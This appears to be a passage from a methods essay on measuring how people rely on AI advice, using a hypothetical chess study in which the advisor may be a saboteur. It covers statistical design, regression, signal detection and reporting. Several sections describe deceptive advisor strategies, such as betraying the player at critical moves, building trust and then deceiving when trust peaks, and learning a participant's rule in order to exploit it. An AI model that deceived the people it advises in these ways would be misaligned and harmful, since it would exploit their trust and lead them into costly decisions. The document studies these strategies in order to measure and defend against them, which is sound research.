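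A competent saboteur would be more dangerous than this, because it wouldn't choose its moments at random. If it always betrays the participant when the game is at stake, the chance of a bad recommendation at that moment is

(0.79 × 0.05) + (0.21 × 1) ≈ 25%

and following makes sense only if a bad move would cost less than three times what a good one would gain. A participant who accepts the advisor's moves in quiet positions and refuses them in critical ones may therefore be behaving quite consistently. A researcher who calculated a single switch fraction for the whole game would miss this.

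The participant's own impression of the move also can't establish how much reliance was justified. Miller and colleagues point out that advice from a powerful oracle is probably either much better or much worse than it looks, depending on whether the oracle is helping or sabotaging the person it advises. So when a suggested move looks sound, that is weaker evidence that it is sound than if the participant had thought of it alone.

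Miller and colleagues also think it is worth measuring the threshold probability of friendliness below which it makes sense to ignore the oracle completely. They would consider it worse news if a player trained to make the best use of advice ignored any oracle less than 40% likely to be friendly than if the threshold were 20%. A higher threshold means that people could safely get help from fewer of the advisors they might face.

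### When the advisor adapts

The most serious objection to all these benchmarks is that they treat the advisor's behaviour as fixed. A rational decision-maker can learn how often advice is right in a given kind of case only if that rate stays stable. A saboteur can adapt to whatever rule the participant uses for deciding when to follow advice, and this can change which rule is best.

Economists have studied this problem for decades. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) showed why someone whose motives are uncertain may benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate information, and when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a simple policy of this kind, in which the advisor tells the truth until trust reaches an upper threshold, deceives until trust falls below a lower one, and then returns to telling the truth.

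This policy can defeat a participant whose arithmetic is perfect. Suppose a saboteur starts deceiving when the participant is at least 75% sure that it is friendly, and stops when that confidence falls below 50%. The participant starts at 40% and revises this belief as before. Nine good moves raise it to 76%. The saboteur then recommends a bad move, which cuts it to 44%, and eight more good moves bring it back to 76%. Only about one recommendation in nine is bad, but it always comes when the participant is most trusting. If the participant follows the advisor only when at least 75% sure that it is friendly, they will ignore all the good moves and follow all the bad ones.

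The participant wrongly assumes that bad moves come at random. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that access to AI advice can't make a perfectly rational person worse off, but only if they know exactly how the AI's advice, their own judgement and the truth are related. Participants can't know the relationship when the advisor keeps changing it.

The same thing can happen to the rule that gave D a benchmark of 26, which was to switch only when unsure. A saboteur that learned the rule could recommend a bad move in every position where D was unsure. D would then lose all eight correct moves gained by switching in those positions and score 18, compared with 20 for ignoring the advisor.

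The objection has less force when the advice follows a script, as it does in the hypothetical study. The recommendations don't depend on what D does, so the researcher can calculate what any rule would have scored. But those scores apply only to that script. A participant who came close to the benchmark would have handled this set of recommendations well, but an advisor that watched them first might still easily mislead them.

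With a live saboteur, the researcher can still use the score a participant would get by ignoring all the advice as a minimum standard. A participant who scores below it would have done better without the advisor, however cleverly the advisor behaved. In isolated positions, the advisor can change this score only by gradually influencing participants' initial choices. In whole games, the researcher would have to estimate it from games played without an advisor.

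The researcher can also estimate how much a saboteur could lower a particular participant's score. D gave up a right move for a wrong one in four of ten cases. If the advisor recommended a bad move in all 40 positions and D kept giving in at the same rate, D would lose 40% of the 20 moves that D gets right alone, and would score 12 instead of 20. This projection is rough, because D might become suspicious or be harder to talk out of the easier moves.

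## Analysing the data

### Choosing the main measure in advance

Before looking at any results, the researcher should decide which measure will answer the main question. The hypothetical study could yield an agreement rate, a switch fraction, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance, several versions of over-reliance, and measures of checking and belief. Suppose the researcher warns half the participants about sabotage and the warning has no effect. Testing for an effect on ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% level would still give about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of at least one significant result. Measures calculated from the same decisions overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

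Researchers can calculate many measures as long as readers know which one they planned to emphasise. Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, analysed the same experiments for the advisor's influence, accuracy, confidence, response times, closeness to an ideal decision-maker, and whether the person and advisor together did better than either alone. The thesis has a preregistration. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether the author had planned to emphasise a particular result.

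Registering a measure doesn't make it the right one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The main measure was the share of correct final answers. Showing people the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications raised it by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But people agreed with correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) and also with wrong advice (64.2% instead of 58.1%). If the advice had been right only 25% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have changed by

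(0.25 × 4.9) − (0.75 × 6.1) ≈ −3.4 points

The main measure therefore depended on how often the AI was right, which a saboteur can change. A better measure for the hypothetical study is the share of good advice that participants adopt minus the share of bad advice they adopt, counting only cases where they disagree with the advisor.

Registered analysis plans sometimes need to change. Von Felten and colleagues added the order of cases to theirs, labelled the affected hypotheses exploratory, and reported that the overall interpretation was the same without the addition.

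### How much information 1,600 decisions contain

The 40 participants make 1,600 decisions, but these are not 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who follows the advisor in the first ten positions will probably follow it in the eleventh. Suppose the correlation between two decisions by the same person is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the variation in whether people follow the advice comes from stable differences between them. Statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *r* is the correlation:

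design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* = 1 + (39 × 0.2) = 8.8

Dividing 1,600 by 8.8 gives the equivalent of about 182 independent decisions. If participants follow the advice half the time, the margin of error on that rate is 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 1,600 decisions as independent would understate it as 2.5 points.

Adding positions hardly helps:

| Design | Decisions | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions |
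|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, 40 positions | 1,600 | 8.8 | 182 |
| 40 people, 80 positions | 3,200 | 16.8 | 190 |
| 80 people, 20 positions | 1,600 | 4.8 | 333 |

Forty people can never provide the equivalent of more than 200 independent decisions (40 / 0.2), however many positions they see. Because of this limit, leaving out the positions where participants already agree with the advisor loses little information. If each person disagrees in 24 positions, the 960 remaining decisions are equivalent to about 171 independent decisions.

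This penalty applies to estimates of how much people follow advice overall and to comparisons between different groups, but not to comparisons of how the same people respond to good and bad advice, because a person's general tendency to follow advice affects both responses and cancels out. If one group of 20 received only good advice and another group of 20 only bad, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14.5 points. When all 40 people receive both kinds, it is about 4.4 points, slightly smaller than it would be with 1,600 independent decisions.

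The margin of 4.4 holds if everyone is equally good at telling good advice from bad. If the gap between good and bad advice varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin grows to about 7.6.

Decisions about the same position are also related, because almost everyone is prone to the same mistake in some positions. In the used-car study, differences between cars mattered more than differences between people. The estimated variation in accuracy between participants was practically zero, but a car one standard deviation harder than average lowered the estimated chance of a correct answer from roughly 64% to 41%. A researcher who ignores this relationship may mistake a peculiarity of a few positions for a general fact about advice.

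(The lack of variation between participants doesn't mean that they all followed the AI equally. With advice that is right 75% of the time, someone who follows 10 points more of both the good and the bad gains only 5 points of accuracy.)

The simplest safe analysis is to calculate one score per person and compare the scores. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* included this as a check on a more complicated model, and the results were much the same. But one score per person doesn't account for differences between positions, and it gives someone with five disagreements as much weight as someone with 30.

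### Separating following from discrimination

A mixed-effects logistic regression deals with both problems. It predicts the probability *p* that a participant who disagrees with the advisor will switch:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bG* + *u* + *v*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of switching, which is 0 when switching and staying are equally likely. *G* is ½ when the advice is good and −½ when it is bad. Each person has their own value of *u*, which is positive if they switch more than average. Each position likewise has its own value of *v*, which is positive if people switch more than average on it. A program estimates *a*, *b* and how widely *u* and *v* vary.

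With this coding, *a* is the general tendency to follow the advisor and *b* is discrimination. Participant D adopted good advice in 7 of 10 disagreements and bad advice in 9 of 18. The log odds are 0.85 for the good advice and 0 for the bad, so for D alone

*a* = (0.85 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.42

*b* = 0.85 − 0 = 0.85

The odds that D switches are about 2.3 times as high for good advice as for bad. If D became more trusting and followed more of both kinds of advice, *a* would rise and *b* would stay the same.

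D's value of *b* is still too high, because D may have been more willing to drop wrong initial choices than right ones, whatever the advice. If we add a term for whether the initial choice was right, *b* depends on the cases where D started out wrong. In those cases D adopted 7 of 10 good recommendations and 5 of 8 bad ones, and the estimate falls from 0.85 to 0.34.

The researcher can also control for how confident the participant was before receiving the advice. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, a 2021 paper on numerical estimates, controls for both initial confidence and initial accuracy. Its main model has a separate term for each participant but accounts for differences between problems only by their level of difficulty.

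The equation above gives everyone the same *b*. The researcher should usually let *b* vary between people and between positions, because otherwise the estimate of the average will seem more precise than it is. Letting *b* vary between people also gives an estimate for each person. The program pulls these estimates towards the average, most strongly for people with few disagreements, so someone who happened to judge three recommendations correctly won't appear exceptionally skilled.

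To test a warning or a new interface, the researcher adds two terms, *cT* + *dGT*, where *T* is 1 for participants who received it and 0 for the rest. The coefficient *c* is the change in following, and *d* is the change in discrimination. For the separate verdicts in the used-car study, the estimate of *d* was −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.34 to 0.30. On the scale of odds, the verdicts could have made people's discrimination from 29% worse to 35% better. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the study doesn't rule out a smaller one.

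For numerical answers, *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes estimating the weight of advice with a mixed-effects regression instead of calculating a ratio for every answer. Those ratios can be absurd, such as the −69.3 in the jar task.

### Signal detection

Psychologists often separate the same two quantities with signal detection theory, which researchers first applied to tasks such as spotting a faint signal among noise. Here, adopting good advice is a hit and adopting bad advice is a false alarm. If *H* and *F* are the rates of each, then

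*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, *d*′, is 0 for someone who adopts both kinds of advice equally often. The other measure, *c*, is positive for people reluctant to take advice and negative for people who take it readily.

For D, *H* is 0.70 and *F* is 0.50, so *d*′ is 0.52 and *c* is −0.26. These are the regression's first estimates in different units. Dividing *b* and *a* by about 1.6 gives 0.52 and 0.26, and *c* has the opposite sign to *a* because *c* measures reluctance. The regression is more useful for the main analysis because it can include positions, confidence and time, but *d*′ is easier to compare with other studies.

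Rates of 0% and 100% have no finite *z*. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of opportunities. With this correction, participants A, B and C, who all followed half the advice, have a *d*′ of 3.38, 0 and 2.19, and each has a *c* of 0. The measures separate the participants well, but they don't account for stakes, such as C's loss of a queen.

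*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These averages give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. People in these studies were therefore about as poor as D at telling good advice from bad, but far more reluctant to follow advice.

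Berger and colleagues used the two numbers to predict whether people with AI advice would do better than a system in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person settles disagreements. The predictions were right in 37 of 41 comparisons.

Some of their adoption rates may be too high. Four of the ten datasets had no initial choices, so the researchers estimated adoption by comparing people with and without advice. They set the rate to zero when people with advice chose the AI's answer less often than people without it. Suppose everyone ignores the advice, and chance alone makes the estimated rate 10% in half the cases and −10% in the rest. Replacing the negative values with zero gives an average of 5% instead of 0%. In a study of sabotage, replacing them would also hide participants who deliberately avoid whatever the advisor recommends.

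A chess researcher doesn't have to sort advice into good and bad at all. The regression can use the number of pawns, *x*, that the participant would gain by switching:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.4 + 0.5*x*

The slope of 0.5 measures how strongly the participant responds to the quality of the advice. The probability of switching reaches 50% when *x* is −0.8, so this participant is as likely as not to accept a move that is almost a pawn worse than their own. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the slope and the 50% point in the same way to study when language models decide to act.

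### When the conditions change who is counted

Many measures of reliance leave out some decisions, such as those in which the participant didn't ask for advice. This can make comparisons between conditions misleading, because the measure may leave out different kinds of people in each condition.

Suppose the advice is optional and the researcher warns 20 of the 40 participants about sabotage. In each group, ten people are unsure of themselves and follow 80% of the advice they see, while ten are confident and follow 40%. The unwarned participants all ask for advice in every position. The warning makes the confident people stop asking but changes nothing else.

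| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 800 | 800 |
| Times participants asked for advice | 800 | 400 |
| Times they followed it | 480 | 320 |
| Followed, as a share of advice seen | 60% | 80% |
| Followed, as a share of all decisions | 60% | 40% |

The warning led nobody to follow more advice, and ten people stopped using it. Reliance still appears to rise among people who saw the advice, because those ten are no longer counted. Shaw and Nave reported follow rates for people who opened their chatbot, and comparing those rates across conditions could mislead in the same way.

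Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the subgroups that choose to ask for advice. The remedy is to compare everyone assigned to each condition, over all decisions, whether or not they asked. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compares people with and without access to AI advice in this way, and finds that access lowered the share of correct answers by more than 15 percentage points in one study. It analyses the number of requests for advice separately.

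Counting only disagreements causes a similar problem. Imagine 20 positions with good advice, ten with an obvious solution and ten with an obscure one. Untrained players miss all 20. They accept the advice in nine of the obvious positions, where they see at once that it is right, and in three of the obscure ones, so their switch fraction is 12/20, or 60%. After some training, they find the obvious moves themselves and disagree with the advisor only in the obscure positions. They still accept the advice in three of those ten, so their switch fraction is 30%. Training seems to have halved their reliance on advice, although they respond to each recommendation exactly as before.

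Including terms for position in the regression helps here, because the regression then compares responses to the same recommendation. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since the people who still disagree about a given position may differ from those who don't. The researcher should therefore also report the results over all 20 positions. The untrained players finish with 12 right moves and the trained players with 13, so the trained players' willingness to take good advice has clearly not collapsed.

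In the hypothetical study, the corresponding figure is how often participants choose the tempting mistake as their final move when the advisor recommends it, compared with when the advisor recommends the best move. The comparison uses all 1,600 decisions.

### Before and after a betrayal

The hypothetical study reveals no answers until the end, so it can't show how participants react to being caught out. Suppose a second version reveals the best move after each position. The obvious analysis compares how much advice people follow before and after the first bad recommendation, but people may also change as they get tired or learn the task. It is better to randomise when the first bad recommendation comes. These could be the shares of good advice that participants adopt when they disagree:

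| First bad recommendation | Positions 1 to 10 | Positions 12 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 11 | 60% | 40% |
| Position 21 | 60% | 66% |

After participants see a betrayal, the share of good advice they follow falls by 20 points. Among participants who have not yet seen one, the share rises by 6 points, so the betrayal probably reduced it by 26 points.

This analysis works only if every participant sees the betrayal. If participants learn only how their own final moves turned out, those who rejected the advisor's bad move may never discover that it was bad. The group that "experienced a betrayal" would then consist of the people most willing to follow the advisor.

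A regression can track slower changes with a term for each position's place in the sequence, and another for whether discrimination changes during the session. Von Felten and colleagues found that when the AI recommended dengue fever too often, people became more likely to diagnose it even before seeing the advice, whereas with a balanced AI they became less likely to. The evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the models the researchers describe have no term for the person, and so treat the 240 decisions each of the 46 participants made as independent.

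Whole games are harder to analyse, because the positions late in a game depend on whether the player followed the advice earlier. Suppose ten players follow every recommendation from a saboteur and lose by move 20, while ten others follow 30% of the recommendations and survive to move 40. The average rate of following advice falls from 65% in the first 20 moves to 30% in the next 20, even though no player's behaviour changed. An analyst could wrongly conclude that players learned to distrust the advisor. Tracking each player separately would avoid this mistake.

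Adjusting for the engine evaluation before each move, to make late positions comparable, removes part of the harm the study is meant to measure if earlier bad advice caused the poor position. The safest comparison is again between whole groups, with each player's complete game as one observation, but that requires hundreds of games. The researcher could also stop some games at a chosen move and give everyone the same new position. Differences in how players treat the next recommendation would then come from their experience with the advisor, not from differences in the position.

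### Models of an advisor whose intentions change

Instead of describing the average change, a researcher can model how each participant revises their opinion of the advisor. A simple model, known as Rescorla–Wagner, moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If a participant thinks the advisor is 80% likely to be right, it turns out to be wrong, and the fraction is 0.2, the new estimate is

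0.80 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.64

A fixed fraction is unrealistic if the advisor may change sides. One error may be bad luck if the advisor has always been steady, but it could mean that a changeable advisor has turned hostile. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) tested a model with three levels: whether the current advice is right, how helpful the advisor tends to be, and how quickly that tendency is changing. The fraction then varies with how steady the advisor seems. It might be 0.1 for a steady advisor, giving a new estimate of 0.72, and 0.4 for a changeable one, giving 0.48.

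The test used 16 pairs of men. In each of 192 rounds, one man, the player, predicted whether a lottery would come up blue or green, using a pie chart that showed the odds. The other, the advisor, had better information, which was right 80% of the time, and held up a coloured card as advice. The advisor earned a bonus if the player's final score landed in certain ranges, so he had a reason to help at first and to mislead once the score was where he wanted it. The player knew that the advisor's intentions might change, but not why.

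Nine of the advisors did roughly what the bonuses encouraged. They helped until the score reached their best range, misled the player to keep it there, and went back to helping when that failed. Four others helped throughout. The remaining three gave confusing advice from the start and were the only ones to earn the largest bonus.

The three-level model described the players' choices better than 11 alternatives, including versions with a fixed fraction. Its estimates also matched what players said when asked whether the advisor was helpful, misleading or uninformative, but the Rescorla–Wagner model's estimates didn't.

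In a control task, blindfolded advisors drew their cards from decks that were right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players gave this advice less weight, and Diaconescu and colleagues suggest that people rely more on advice given intentionally. But the advisors who weren't blindfolded were right in 74% of rounds. If the blindfolded advisors drew equally from both kinds of deck, their advice was right only about half the time, which would be reason enough to give it less weight.

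The model is a promising way to analyse a study of sabotage, but it treats changes in the advisor's intentions as independent of what the player does. As Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not represent an advisor that watches the player and waits for the right moment to sabotage them.

The model is also poor at characterising individuals. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 people do a version of the task twice, two weeks apart. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the two sessions, most of the model's estimates scored below 0.5. One scored 0.04, though this rose to 0.40 without a few influential participants. Simple measures did little better, with overall accuracy scoring 0.61 and the share of advice that people followed scoring below 0.5.

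The model was part of the problem. When Karvelis and colleagues fitted it to the choices of simulated participants with known characteristics, it recovered three of the seven poorly. Researchers should run this check before collecting data. People also followed more advice in the second session, perhaps because they had stopped worrying that the experimenters were deceiving them.

Low reliability makes it harder to explain who relies on advice. If a measure of reliance has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 with a perfectly measured personality trait will appear as about 0.35. Researchers can still compare groups, but they shouldn't label a participant gullible from one session.

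### What to report

A researcher could report the hypothetical study's main result like this: "The 40 participants disagreed with the advisor in 960 of 1,600 decisions. They adopted 62% of good advice and 52% of bad advice, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 18, allowing for repeated decisions by the same people)." This gives readers both rates, the difference, its uncertainty and the number of decisions the researcher left out.

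Some common results are misleading if they appear alone:

| Result | What else could explain it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rose with the advisor | Most of the advice happened to be good | Adoption of good and bad advice separately |
| Participants rejected most bad advice | They rejected most advice of any kind | The share of good advice they adopted |
| People who asked for advice followed it more | Different people asked | The number who asked, and the effect of assignment over all decisions |
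| Following declined during the game | The heaviest followers had already lost | Each player's own change, and how many were still playing |
| The average participant followed half the advice | Half followed everything and half nothing | The spread across participants |
| A warning had no significant effect | The study was too small to detect one | The interval for the effect |

The report should also include the exact instructions participants received, the share of advice that was bad, how the researcher chose the positions, and the rules for excluding people or answers. It should give each measure's formula and the number of decisions in the denominator. A table like D's, with the totals for all participants, would let readers calculate most of the alternative measures.

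If participants have consented, the researcher should also publish each individual decision, with an anonymous code for the participant, the position, the order in which it appeared, the initial choice, the advice and the final choice. Other researchers could then check whether the result depends on a few people or positions, and apply measures devised after the study began.
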